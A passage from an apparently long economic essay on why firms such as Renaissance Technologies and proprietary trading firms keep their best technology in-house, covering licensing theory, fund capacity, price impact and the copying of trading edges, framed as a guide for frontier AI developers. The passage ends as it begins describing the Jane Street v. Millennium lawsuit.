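# Firms that keep their best technology for in-house use: precedents outside AI and what they imply for frontier AI

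## Using a technology or selling it: the basic choice

A firm that owns a valuable technology can sell it or use it to run its own business better than its competitors. Some of the most profitable examples of in-house use come from finance. Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm that the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982, trades on statistical models of market prices and keeps its best fund, Medallion, almost entirely for its own staff. According to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, a review of Gregory Zuckerman's book on the firm, Medallion had earned $100 billion in trading profits since 1988. Proprietary trading firms go further by trading only with their owners' capital, and they keep their algorithms secret. Outside finance, Google ran its business for years on computing systems that no other company could buy.

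Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face a similar choice. Whether these older cases are a guide to that choice depends on why the owners kept their technology and what they kept.

### Three ways to earn from a technology

In-house use means the owner uses a technology in its own business and does not sell, license or rent it to others. Selling the output means outsiders pay for what the technology produces but never receive the technology itself. Selling the technology means the buyer gets the technology itself, whether as a patent license, a machine or a copy of the code, and can use it for its own purposes.

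The last two are different, though people often blur them, as Medallion shows. The fund once had outside investors. One of them, Philippe Bonnefoy, recalled in Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* that he used to dial a Manhattan phone number to hear a recording of the monthly returns. Investors like him received returns from the fund's algorithms. When Renaissance later removed them, it stopped selling them Medallion's output, but it had never sold the algorithms to anyone outside the firm.

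An owner can also mix the forms, selling some output while keeping the best for itself. Renaissance went on selling outsiders the returns of other, larger funds, which did much worse than Medallion. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 percent, while two of the funds open to outsiders had lost about 23 and 34 percent by late December, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*. It is not clear from these figures how much of the underlying technology the funds share.

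The same distinction applies to AI. A developer that charges for a model's answers sells output, while one that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, hands over the technology. The two differ in what the customer can do next. An investor cannot use a return to start a rival fund, but a licensee with the fund's code probably can start one.

### The owner's comparison

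Suppose the owner is already using the technology profitably. Selling it as well makes sense if

fees − cost of making and supporting a product > profit lost in the owner's own market.

Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, named the two main effects of licensing a technology. The revenue effect is the money buyers pay the owner. The rent dissipation effect is the profit the owner loses because those buyers now compete with it.

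In a hypothetical example, a firm earns 100 as the only user of a technology. If it sold the technology to a rival, competition would push prices down and each firm would earn 35 before any fee. Assuming the rival earns nothing without the technology, it would pay at most 35, its entire profit. The owner would then earn at most 70, with 35 from its own business and 35 in fees, so it should not sell. Selling would be more profitable only if the two firms' combined profit before the fee exceeded 100.

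Now suppose the buyers are 50 companies in unrelated markets, each willing to pay 4. None of them competes with the owner, so selling to them takes nothing from its existing business. Turning the in-house tool into a product that outsiders can use costs 60. The fees come to 200, so selling adds 140 to the 100 the owner already earns. The owner does much better selling to these companies than to the rival, even though each would pay only about a ninth as much.

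Arora and Fosfuri write the rivalry part of the problem as a formula. Let π(N) be the profit of each firm when N firms have the technology. If the owner licenses one more firm and collects all of that firm's profit, its gain is

2π(N + 1) − π(N).

With the invented numbers this is 2 × 35 − 100 = −30. The result is negative for a sole owner whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn between them, which is the usual case. No fee can repair this, because the two firms together have less to divide than the owner had alone. (Arora and Fosfuri set aside two familiar exceptions: an owner that is worse at exploiting the invention than its licensee, and one that wants to establish its technology as a standard.)

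The answer can change when other firms already compete in the market. In the simplest version of their model, firms sell identical goods, demand is linear, marginal cost is zero, and each firm's profit is proportional to 1/(N + 1)², where N is the number of firms. If a monopolist earns 100, two firms earn about 44 each, three earn 25 each and four earn 16 each. Suppose two firms own equivalent technologies. If one of them licenses a newcomer and takes all the newcomer's profit, it gets 25 + 25 = 50, up from 44, while its competitor drops from 44 to 25. The competitor's best reply is to license a newcomer too, which raises its profit from 25 to 32. Both owners then earn 32, less than the 44 each would have earned if neither had licensed.

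So a lone owner protects its own profit by keeping the technology, while an owner with close competitors may sell because part of the damage falls on those competitors. But the first owner's gain from selling, from 44 to 50, is small, and it disappears if the newcomer keeps more than about a fifth of its profit, which is not a lot to ask in a negotiation. Arora and Fosfuri note that licensors on average capture only a share of the profit a license generates, and that writing the contract and teaching the buyer to use the technology also cost money.

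Licensing patterns across the chemical industry fit the theory reasonably well. Arora and Fosfuri found extensive licensing in petrochemicals, air separation, and pulp and paper, where producers sell similar goods. They found limited licensing in pharmaceuticals and organic chemicals, where products differ and a licensee making the owner's variety takes most of its sales from the owner. They also expect research laboratories with no product of their own to license more than large producers do, since a laboratory has no sales to lose.

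There is less direct evidence that licensing hurts sellers in their own market. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden*, a study of licensing contracts, found that firms licensing out valuable technology had slower growth in market share, and that licensors asked for stronger payment terms to compensate. This is what rent dissipation predicts. But a firm whose market share is already stalling has more reason to seek license fees, so the slow growth could be a cause of the licensing rather than an effect.

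### Why a secret is hard to sell

The comparison so far assumes that buyer and seller can agree on what the technology is worth. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why they often cannot. A trader who has found a rule that predicts tomorrow's wheat price might, for example, offer it to a bank for a million dollars. The bank cannot tell what the rule is worth until it sees the rule, and by then it has no need to pay for it. Economists call this the disclosure problem.

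Resale makes the problem worse because information costs little or nothing to copy. Without legal protection, a single buyer can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. Arrow concluded that the original possessor could then keep an effective monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it. He thought this a poor outcome because it wastes knowledge that others could use, and the possessor may exploit it less well than they would.

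This problem has partial solutions. A patent lets an inventor show the invention and still forbid others to use it, although Arrow doubted that any law could fully protect something so intangible. A buyer can also estimate what information is worth from the average value of similar information in the past, but that average is a crude guide to any particular item.

Selling the output avoids much of the difficulty. Medallion's investors could judge the fund by its returns without understanding its trading rules, and they paid very high fees on that evidence. According to *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler 2017), the fund charged 5 percent of assets and then 44 percent of the remaining profit, while a conventional hedge fund charged 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profit. By the same account, Medallion's gross return averaged 71.8 percent from 1994 to 2014, which would leave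 investors about 37 percent after those fees. Bonnefoy told Bloomberg that even after Renaissance raised its fees to this level, the fund was still well ahead of everyone else.

Arrow's argument explains why Renaissance would have struggled to sell its algorithms at a fair price, but not why it stopped selling Medallion's returns. The disclosure problem had not prevented those sales, so the firm must have stopped because the fund could usefully trade only a limited amount of money.

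### Imitation and complementary assets

Arrow left open who profits when an invention does reach the market. The economist David Teece took up that question in a well-known 1986 article, and *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version, sets out his framework. In it, who profits depends mainly on how easily others can imitate the technology and on who controls the complementary assets. Ease of imitation depends on legal protection and on the technology itself, because written knowledge spreads more easily than know-how that people can pass on only by demonstration. Complementary assets are the other things needed to earn money from the technology, such as factories, distribution, data or customers.

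If imitation is hard and the complementary assets are ordinary and available from many suppliers, the owner can simply license the technology. Teece's example is Universal Oil Products, which made a business of developing and licensing refining processes for the petroleum industry. If imitation is easy and the assets are specialized, the owner has to control those assets or lose the profit to whoever does.

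EMI, a British company that also sold phonograph records and movies, introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric and another firm, Technicare, already had experience selling and servicing medical equipment. Once the scanner was on the market, they could also study it and copy its essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

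EMI could not realistically have kept the scanner for in-house use, because it did not run hospitals. But the case shows that selling a product lets competitors take it apart, a cost that a simple comparison of fees and lost profit can miss. Teece observes that a trade secret survives only if the firm can offer its product to the public while keeping the underlying technology hidden, which is usually possible only for formulas and for industrial or commercial processes. A method of trading or of running a data center is a process in this sense, because customers see the result but not the method.

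Keeping a process in-house is worth most to a firm with a large business to apply it to. Winter's *The Logic of Appropriability* (2006) connects Arrow to Teece on this point, arguing that an innovator's own use of an innovation captures a large part of the return when the firm is big and secrecy works. A method that saves one dollar per unit is worth ten million dollars a year to a manufacturer of ten million units a year, but nothing to an inventor without a factory until somebody else adopts it. Winter thinks the prospects are grim for an inventor with only a good idea and a weak patent. Google had a large business to apply its technology to, but trading firms don't need one, because a trading algorithm mostly needs capital and access to an exchange, and a firm can get both without being an industrial giant.

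Keeping a technology in-house works less well the more uses it has outside the owner's industry. In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Teece (2018) counts AI among what he calls enabling technologies, which many industries can build into their own products. An owner can rarely afford to enter all of those industries, so one that only uses the technology in-house forgoes most of its value. Selling it may not earn the owner much either, since Teece argues that pioneers of such technologies typically collect only a tiny fraction of the value they create, because licenses are hard to enforce and the buyers hold the complementary assets.

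### What the choice depends on

Six conditions, then, bear on whether an owner does better by keeping its technology or by selling.

- Capacity. A trading strategy can use only so much capital before more money lowers its total profit. When the owners' own money is enough to fill the strategy, outside investors take up room that the owners could use themselves.
- Rivalry. Selling to a direct competitor usually costs a sole owner more than it brings in, and a competitor will also pay less if it suspects that others will be offered the same thing. Buyers in unrelated markets do no such harm, and an owner whose rivals already have something equivalent has less to protect.
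- Secrecy. Keeping a technology in-house pays only for as long as others fail to copy it or discover it for themselves. If they will have it next year regardless, the owner may as well collect fees now.
- Complementary assets. An owner with the customers, data, equipment or capital to exploit the technology fully has little need of licensees.
- The cost of making a product. An in-house tool has to work only for the people who built it. Customers expect documentation, support and reliability, and the owner must pay for these before it knows how many customers there will be.
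- The need for outside capital. A firm that cannot finance its own use of a technology has to raise money from someone, and selling the technology or its output is one way to do it. A firm that can live on its own profits is free to sell nothing.

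## Limited capacity: why Renaissance closed the Medallion fund

Renaissance needed other people's money when it started Medallion in 1988. By the end of 2005 it had returned nearly all of it, and the fund has since belonged to the firm's staff and a few people close to them. Renaissance says it did this because Medallion can trade only so much before its returns fall. That fits the record fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Renaissance sent outsiders away instead of raising their fees. They were paying some of the highest fees in the industry, and Renaissance could have charged them even more.

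### From open fund to staff fund

According to Bloomberg, Medallion gained 8.8 percent in 1988 and lost 4.1 percent in 1989, then returned 56 percent after fees in 1990, when it concentrated on shorter-term trading. Gains of 39.4, 34 and 39.1 percent followed in the early 1990s, and investors clamored to get in. In 1993 Renaissance stopped taking new money from outsiders, but those already in the fund could stay.

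Renaissance also charged outside investors more, raising its share of profits from 20 percent to 44 percent while keeping the yearly charge on assets at 5 percent. Accounts of the timing don't quite agree. Institutional Investor reported fees of 5 and 44 percent in 2005, when the outsiders were leaving, but two years later Teitelbaum wrote in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* that the firm generally took 36 percent of profits.

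After returning capital to outside investors for years, Renaissance asked its staff in 2005 to buy out those who remained. From 2006, the Medallion fund would be open only to employees, former employees and their families. Mark Silber, the firm's finance chief, told Financial News that the firm wanted to limit the fund's size to keep its returns high. Institutional Investor was somewhat skeptical, because it thought $5.4 billion in assets was a lot for a fund trying to limit its size.

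By 2016 Renaissance was capping the fund at between $9 billion and $10 billion, about twice the level of a decade earlier, and paying out profits every six months to keep it there. Medallion earned more than 29 percent after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018, yet its assets stayed at about $10 billion (Whyte 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). If investors had left their profits in and the fund had kept earning 29 percent, $10 billion would have become about $99 billion over those nine years. But Simons thought the trading algorithms would stop working if Medallion got too large (Oster and Burton 2024, *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*).

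### What Medallion earned

Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book on Simons, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, made Medallion's yearly returns public. Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at UCLA, analyzed them in a short paper that December and called the fund the ultimate counterexample to the efficient market hypothesis. Before fees, the returns averaged 66 percent a year from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. The fund's 1989 loss appears only after fees. After fees, the returns averaged almost 40 percent a year from 1988 through 2023, by Oster and Burton's figures.

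Cornell calculated that $100 compounding at Medallion's returns before fees would have grown to nearly $399 million by the end of 2018. The same $100 in the US stock market would have grown to $1,910. Even an investor who knew in advance whether stocks or Treasury bills would do better each month, and switched accordingly, would have turned $100 into $331,288.

The $399 million is a bit misleading. It assumes that every gain was reinvested at the same return, which Renaissance's payouts prevented. A fund that started with $10 million and compounded at Medallion's rates would have held about $40 trillion by 2018. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, argue that compounding the yearly returns is a mistake. They instead use the fund's size and trading profits, assume a financing rate of 3 percent, and estimate a compounded return of 32.6 percent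 a year before fees. They also estimate that Simons's own wealth grew 25.6 percent a year over the 33 years to 2020, which probably understates what he earned because he gave a lot of money away.

Cornell's average measures how much the fund earned in a typical year on the capital it held, while Guo and Liu's figure is closer to how fast its investors could build wealth. The yearly return matters more in explaining why Renaissance removed outsiders, because they took a share of each year's profit.

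The profits came from a large number of small bets. Zuckerman describes thousands of short-term positions at any time, some betting that a price would rise and others that it would fall, with some lasting as long as one or two weeks. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75 percent of its millions of trades. The figure is secondhand, but it shows how such a small advantage can be worth billions. If each bet independently wins or loses $1 at that rate, 10,000 bets have an expected gain of $150 and a typical swing of about $100 either way, so a loss is still quite possible. A million bets have an expected gain of $15,000 and a typical swing of only about $1,000.

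The fund therefore has to trade a lot, and Teitelbaum reported that it replaced its holdings dozens of times a year. It also trades with borrowed money. Documents that Renaissance filed with the US Department of Labor show that its stock-trading group, which produced most of the profit by 2016, used leverage of four to five times its capital. At that level, $10 billion of investors' money supports $40 billion to $50 billion of positions.

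### How large orders move prices

A fund that trades often on thin margins is very sensitive to trading costs, and one of them, price impact, grows with the fund. Price impact is the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price against the trader. Suppose a fund wants to buy a stock at $50. Once it has bought all the shares on offer at that price, it has to pay $50.01 for the next batch, then $50.02, and other traders who notice the buying may raise their own prices. The fund can split its order into small pieces and spread them over the day, but together they still push the price up. Selling pushes the price down in the same way.

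Researchers have found that the size of this effect follows a fairly simple rule, the square-root law:

price movement ÷ daily volatility ≈ c × √(quantity traded ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is how much the stock's price typically moves in a day, daily volume is how many shares change hands, and c is a number close to 1 that varies from stock to stock. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. (For very small orders the movement is closer to proportional.)

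Earlier tests of the square-root law mostly used the private records of particular hedge funds, which are small, non-random samples. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, instead used every order that every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange placed between January 2012 and November 2019. They treated a trader's consecutive buys, or consecutive sells, as parts of one large order and measured how far the price moved while the trader carried it out. Then they estimated the exponent, which should be 0.5 if the law holds.

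Sato and Kanazawa measured the exponent in 2,299 stock samples, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a 2015 change to the exchange's system. The exponents averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To see whether the stocks really differed, they simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly and measured those in the same way. The simulated exponents also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The method therefore slightly underestimates the exponent, and most of the variation between stocks is sampling noise. After correcting for the bias, they got an average of 0.500.

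They repeated the test for 1,293 individual traders and found an average exponent of 0.493. This result matters more for Renaissance because it suggests that even a skilled trader's price impact grows with roughly the square root of order size. Skill might still lower c. Bloomberg describes Renaissance's researchers studying how their own trades moved the markets, and the Duke finance professor Campbell Harvey told Whyte that the fund's execution "must be stellar". But the Tokyo data cover only one country's stocks, and Medallion also trades futures, bonds and currencies around the world.

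The law is a serious problem for a growing fund because trading costs rise faster than order size. Suppose a stock trades $100 million a day with a daily volatility of 2 percent, and c is 0.84, the average across the Tokyo stocks. Buying $1 million of it, or 1 percent of the day's volume, moves the price by about 0.17 percent. If the price rises along the same curve while the order fills, the buyer pays on average two-thirds of that movement, or about $1,100. Buying $4 million moves the price by about 0.34 percent and costs about $9,000, which is eight times the cost for an order four times as large.

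Now suppose the fund's algorithm correctly predicts that the stock will rise by 0.2 percent. The $1 million order gains $2,000 and costs $1,100, for a profit of $900. The $4 million order gains $8,000 and costs $9,000, so it loses $1,000 on a correct prediction. (Selling the stock again would cost more in both cases.)

### The best size for a fund

The same arithmetic applies to a whole fund. If the fund grows by making each of its trades larger, the gains from its predictions rise in proportion to its capital, while the cost of price impact rises with capital to the power of 1.5. An illustrative formula for annual profit is

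profit = K − 0.211 K^1.5,

where K is the fund's capital in billions of dollars. The first term means that each dollar would earn a dollar a year if trading had no effect on prices. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that profit peaks at about the size where Renaissance holds Medallion.

| Capital ($ billion) | Gain before price impact | Cost of price impact | Profit | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
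| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 53% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 15 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 2.7 | 18% |
| 20 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 6% |

At $10 billion the fund still returns 33 percent, but one more dollar adds nothing to total profit, because the extra price impact on all the fund's trades cancels whatever that dollar earns. A new investor would receive the same 33 percent as everyone else, and all of it would come out of the other investors' share. This is why a fund can turn money away even when its returns are high.

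The owners should stop growing the fund slightly before profit peaks, because they could invest the money elsewhere. If other investments earn 8 percent, the best size for the fund is about $8.4 billion. Profit is then about $60 million below the peak, but $1.6 billion is free for other uses. Paying out profits every six months makes sense for the same reason.

In this model, capacity depends on the market as well as the fund. By the square-root law, doubling the trading volume in every stock would double the fund's best size. Better predictions, cheaper execution, or new kinds of trades that do not add to the old ones would also raise it. Any of these could explain how Medallion's cap rose from about $5 billion to about $10 billion in a decade, but outsiders cannot easily tell which did. They also cannot check the cap itself, because Renaissance has never published what Medallion would earn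 at other sizes. The evidence for a limit is the firm's statements, its willingness to pay out billions it could have kept in the fund, and a law of price impact that makes some limit very likely.

### Why not keep the outsiders and charge them more?

A limit on size is a reason to keep the fund small, but it doesn't determine whose money should be in it. Berk and Green's *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) gives the standard account of how a manager's skill, the size of a fund and its fees are related. In their model, some managers have skill, but their costs rise faster than the money they manage. Investors judge skill from past returns and move their money to the managers with the best records, until those managers' funds are so large or so expensive that investors can expect no more from them after fees than from an index fund of similar risk. The managers then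 keep the whole value of their skill.

This is a problem for the simple capacity explanation of Medallion's closure. Take the illustrative fund at $10 billion, with a profit of $3.33 billion, and suppose anyone can earn 8 percent elsewhere. If outsiders supply all the capital and the fees leave them just 8 percent, they receive $0.8 billion and Renaissance collects $2.53 billion. If insiders supply the capital instead, they receive the full $3.33 billion but give up the $0.8 billion their money could have earned elsewhere, so they also come out $2.53 billion ahead. If Renaissance set its fees perfectly, it would have no reason to prefer its own money.

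Actual fees were nowhere near that high. With a gross return of 66 percent, a 5 percent management fee and a 44 percent performance fee, an outside investor kept about 34 percent. Each outside dollar in a full fund therefore cost the insiders about 34 cents a year. Replacing it with a dollar of their own would have cost them only the 8 cents or so that their dollar could have earned elsewhere. Even at those fees, the outsiders who stayed from 1993 to 2005 were getting a bargain.

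Renaissance needed outside investors until its own people were rich enough to fill the fund. Suppose the insiders have $2 billion in the illustrative fund. Alone, they earn $1.4 billion a year. If outsiders add $8 billion and pay a 5% management fee and 44% of profits, the insiders earn about $2.1 billion, including fees. With $5 billion of their own, the insiders earn $2.64 billion alone but only $2.54 billion if outsiders fill the rest of the fund, because total profit rises by less than the outsiders' share after fees. Once the insiders have $10 billion, another $5 billion from outsiders lowers the fund's total profit from $3.3 billion to $2.7 billion, so no fee can make admitting them worthwhile.

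The dates fit the limited-capacity explanation quite well. Renaissance closed the fund to new money in 1993, when it presumably had as much as it could use, and removed the remaining outside money twelve years later, when its staff could afford to buy the outsiders out. At 35 percent a year, $100 million becomes about $3.7 billion in twelve years, before taxes and spending, and the owners were collecting fees as well. If secrecy or dislike of clients had been the main motive, the firm could have returned the outsiders' money much earlier. Borrowing also helped Renaissance do without outside investors, because banks charge interest rather than a share of the profits. The firm could build positions several times larger than its own capital without giving investors any more of the gains.

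Renaissance could have raised the fee instead of closing the fund, but few investors would have accepted the fee required. To leave outsiders with an 8 percent return when the gross return was 66 percent, Renaissance would have had to take about 87 percent of profits on top of the 5 percent of assets. Outsiders would have received almost none of the gains while bearing their full share of any loss. If trading lost 20 percent in a year, they would lose 25 percent including the asset fee, more than they would gain in three good years at 8 percent. Medallion had no such year, but investors in the 1990s could not have known that it never would, and they could not inspect the algorithms to find out. This is a milder form of Arrow's disclosure problem. The staff were the only investors who could see what they were buying, so it makes sense that they valued the fund most.

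Room in the fund is also a valuable way to pay people. Renaissance lets employees buy an amount of Medallion that depends on their contribution to the firm as a whole, and it invests part of their pay in the fund for several years. A rival can match a salary, but it cannot easily offer an investment that returns 35 percent a year. Peter Brown, who now runs the firm, says in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023) that when the firm's stock-trading system had only lost money, he put his life savings into the company's funds to motivate himself.

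Staff pay fees too, up to the same 5 and 44 that outsiders paid. The fees go to the firm's owners, so the owners still collected them after the fund closed to outsiders. Simons held between 25 and 50 percent of the firm in 2007, according to regulatory filings that Teitelbaum cites. Having their own money in the fund also gave employees more reason to work hard for it and to stay. This is probably the best argument that Renaissance would have wanted its staff's money in the fund even if outsiders had agreed to pay more.

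Secrecy seems less important to the decision, because outside investors learned little. They heard about some signals, such as the French market being slightly less likely to rise on cloudy days in Paris. But Brown later said this one made little money, and the firm could have kept even that to itself. Harvey thinks secrecy benefited in another way, because employees with a good reason to stay do not take ideas to competitors. That benefit requires keeping employees invested in the fund, but it doesn't require excluding outsiders.

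Avoiding withdrawals is a more plausible motive. Clients tend to ask for their money back after losses, and a fund moves prices against itself most when it has to sell quickly. But removing outside clients cannot have protected Medallion completely. Renaissance's executives nearly began selling positions in August 2007, when many quantitative funds lost heavily, even though the outsiders had already left. A fund that borrows several times its capital also depends on its lenders, who can demand repayment even when clients cannot withdraw.

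A hedge fund consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper suggested to Whyte that Medallion is really a technology business that needs some capital but not a lot, and that its edge grows with what it spends on researchers, computers and data. On this view, it is a mistake to compare Medallion with ordinary investment funds, and a 66 percent return on capital is no stranger than a high return at a software company with few physical assets. This fits with limited capacity. If $10 billion is all the fund can use and the owners already have it, they have little use for a client's capital.

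### The funds Renaissance did sell

Renaissance continued to manage money for other people in separate funds. In August 2005, as it was buying out Medallion's last outsiders, it opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, which Simons said could in theory manage up to $100 billion. The fund had raised $2.6 billion by early December. A year later Renaissance had to limit new investments to $1.5 billion a month, and by September 2007 the fund held $25.6 billion. In October 2007 the firm added a futures fund that it said had room for $50 billion.

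Renaissance's funds for outside investors were different products from Medallion from the start. In Brown's telling, the idea came around 2000, when Simons returned from a meeting of MIT's investment committee and asked whether Brown would advise a Rockefeller to put her money in the S&P 500. Brown said no, because the index carried too much risk for its return. Simons then asked about a fund with similar returns and much lower risk. Brown agreed that it would be a good investment, and Simons told him to build it. An endowment might reasonably want such a fund, but it would be less attractive to anyone who could invest in Medallion.

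The equities fund could take far more money than Medallion because it traded far less, keeping its positions for months or longer. Suppose two funds each have $10 billion, with no borrowing, and price impact costs them 0.1 percent of whatever they trade. One replaces its portfolio 50 times a year, so it buys $500 billion and sells $500 billion, which costs it $1 billion, or 10 percent of its capital. The other replaces its portfolio once a year, which costs it $20 million, or 0.2 percent. The slower fund can grow much larger before price impact becomes a serious problem, but it also earns less because it has far fewer chances each year to profit from a prediction.

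So outside money did little harm in the equities fund. The insiders could perhaps fill a $10 billion fund themselves, but not one with room for $100 billion, and most of that capacity would have earned nothing without clients. Renaissance charged these clients much less than it charged Medallion's investors. It turned out to need far less than $100 billion of capacity, as its three funds for outsiders together held about $26 billion in 2016.

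Their results have been ordinary. The equities fund lost 16 percent in 2008, when Medallion gained 82.4 percent. By the end of 2020, the equities fund had earned 8.05 percent a year since its launch, compared with 9.6 percent for the S&P 500, so it fell short of even the index-like returns Simons had asked for.

In 2020, Medallion gained 76 percent while the equities fund lost about 23 percent. An investor in Medallion told Institutional Investor that the two funds run on the same software under the same senior managers, but that the equities fund holds its positions for six months to a year and Medallion for a much shorter time. His account suggests that the difference in returns did not come from Renaissance keeping its good technology and selling something inferior. When the pandemic upset the historical patterns on which both funds relied, Medallion had large swings in March and then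 adapted, and its greater leverage increased its gains as markets recovered. The slower equities fund was left with positions it had chosen before the pandemic.

This account comes from one investor, who has an interest in defending the firm. But it fits what we know about price impact, because even identical software would give very different results at such different speeds. It doesn't show that the division is fair to the outside clients. If some trades are profitable only in small amounts, people with their own savings in Medallion have to decide which fund gets them.

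More recent results for the outside funds are better, though still uneven. Taub (2025) reported in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* that the equities fund gained 12.65 percent in November 2025, after a bad October had left it up just 2.34 percent for the year. In 2026 it was up 12.3 percent through October, and Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha, the other fund that had done badly in 2020, was up 22.4 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Both funds made money that October, while many large competitors lost it.

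## Profits that shrink when copied: proprietary trading firms

Medallion's outside investors took part of the fund's profits, but they could not use its algorithms to trade against it, as a rival firm with the same algorithms could. The main danger for a proprietary trading firm is that a rival will copy its edge, which is its ability to predict prices or trade better than others. An edge is usually the firm's most valuable possession, and it earns less once another firm has it. In 2024 Jane Street, now the largest of these firms by trading revenue, sued a competitor for taking one of its strategies and said that half the profit had disappeared within weeks.

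### How the firms earn money

Market making is the most visible part of the business. A market maker posts a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher price at which it will sell, so that others can trade immediately. If it buys a share at $20.00 and sells it at $20.02, it earns two cents, or a cent on each trade.

A trading firm risks losing money when it trades with someone who knows more. Suppose that out of every 100 shares, the firm trades 90 with people who have no special information and earns a cent on each. It trades the other 10 with people who know the price is about to move, and loses five cents on each. It makes 90 − 50 = 40 cents. If an algorithm can detect half of those losing trades in time for the firm to withdraw its price, the firm makes 90 − 25 = 65 cents instead. Customers see the same two-cent spread in both cases.

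Arbitrage means buying something in one form and selling it at a higher price in another. Jane Street started by trading American depositary receipts, which are US-traded certificates for foreign shares, and later moved into exchange-traded funds, according to 金融界's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. If a fund's shares trade at $100.05 while the stocks behind each share are worth $100.00, a firm can sell a share and buy the stocks. When the two prices meet, it keeps the five cents, minus its costs.

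A firm can also buy simply because its model predicts that a price will rise over the next few seconds or hours. The three activities overlap a lot. A market maker with a good forecast will raise both its buying and selling prices when it expects a rise, so it ends up holding more of what is about to gain value.

### What a second user costs

If only one firm notices the five-cent gap between the fund and its stocks, it can trade slowly and collect most of the five cents on each share. Once a second firm notices, each has to act before the other does, and will settle for four cents, then three. The firms split the trades and earn less on each one. The rest of the five cents goes to other people in the market, who get better prices.

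*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) sets out the standard model of this kind of trading, which gives a rough idea of how much profits shrink when copied. In the model, a trader knows what an asset is worth, other people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and dealers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The informed trader limits the size of its order, because a large one would push the price toward the true value. If n traders have the same information and trade once, their combined profit is proportional to √n/(n + 1).

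| Traders with the information | Combined profit | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 47 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 57 | 5.7 |

A second user therefore costs the first more than half its profit, but most of that loss goes to the second user, and together they lose only 6 of the original 100. On these numbers, selling to one rival is a bad deal but not a terrible one, because the owner would have 94 instead of 100 if the rival paid over its entire profit.

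The model probably understates the lost profit, because real traders trade more than once. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) lets informed traders place orders repeatedly. A lone informed trader can spread out its orders so that prices reflect the information gradually. Two traders who know the same thing each hurry to trade before the other, and the more frequent the rounds of trading, the sooner competition eliminates their profit. As the time between rounds approaches zero, the profit disappears almost at once. Electronic markets, where firms can place thousands of orders in a second, are much closer to this case than to a single round of trading.

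### Selling market information

In *A Monopolistic Market for Information*, Admati and Pfleiderer (1986) asked what an owner of market information should do when each extra sale makes the information less valuable to every buyer. In their model, the owner sells to traders who use the information in the same market. The buyers' orders push the price toward the true value, so anyone watching the price learns part of what the buyers paid for.

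So the owner may earn more by selling a worse product. If the owner adds random error to the forecast, buyers trade more cautiously and the price reveals less. Giving each buyer a different error works better still. A shared error would lead all the buyers to make the same mistake and push it into the price, whereas separate errors mostly cancel out across many buyers.

The owner could also sell shares in a fund that trades on the information, as Renaissance did with Medallion. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares this with selling the information directly. A fund lets the owner control how heavily anyone trades on the information. By charging a fee on each share, the owner can also discourage investors from putting in so much that the fund's own orders reveal the information. But the fee makes investors buy less than they otherwise would, so the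 owner may collect less from each of them than from a direct sale. The better choice depends mainly on how much the price reveals. A fund tends to be more profitable when the price reveals a lot, but a direct sale can be more profitable when unrelated trading hides most of the buyers' activity.

The owner's remaining option is to sell nothing and trade alone. This is best for an owner with plenty of capital and little fear of risk, because competing traders together earn less than one trader can alone. An owner who has little capital or is cautious will trade too little to use the information fully and may gain by selling some of it, as Admati and Pfleiderer argued in a 1988 paper on owners who can both trade and sell.

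A large proprietary trading firm is close to the ideal case for trading alone, because it has billions of dollars of its own and makes so many small bets that the risk on any one hardly matters. A lone analyst with a good forecast but modest savings is closer to the opposite case, and might sensibly publish a newsletter. These models also assume that buyers know how good the information is. Arrow's disclosure problem makes a direct sale harder than the models suggest, which is another reason to prefer a fund or trading alone.

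### Jane Street v. Millennium

Firms rarely announce that a strategy of theirs has been copied, so there are few chances to observe how much copying costs them. The best is probably the lawsuit Jane Street filed in April 2024 against Millennium, a hedge fund firm managing more than $60 billion, and Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, two traders who had left Jane Street to join it.

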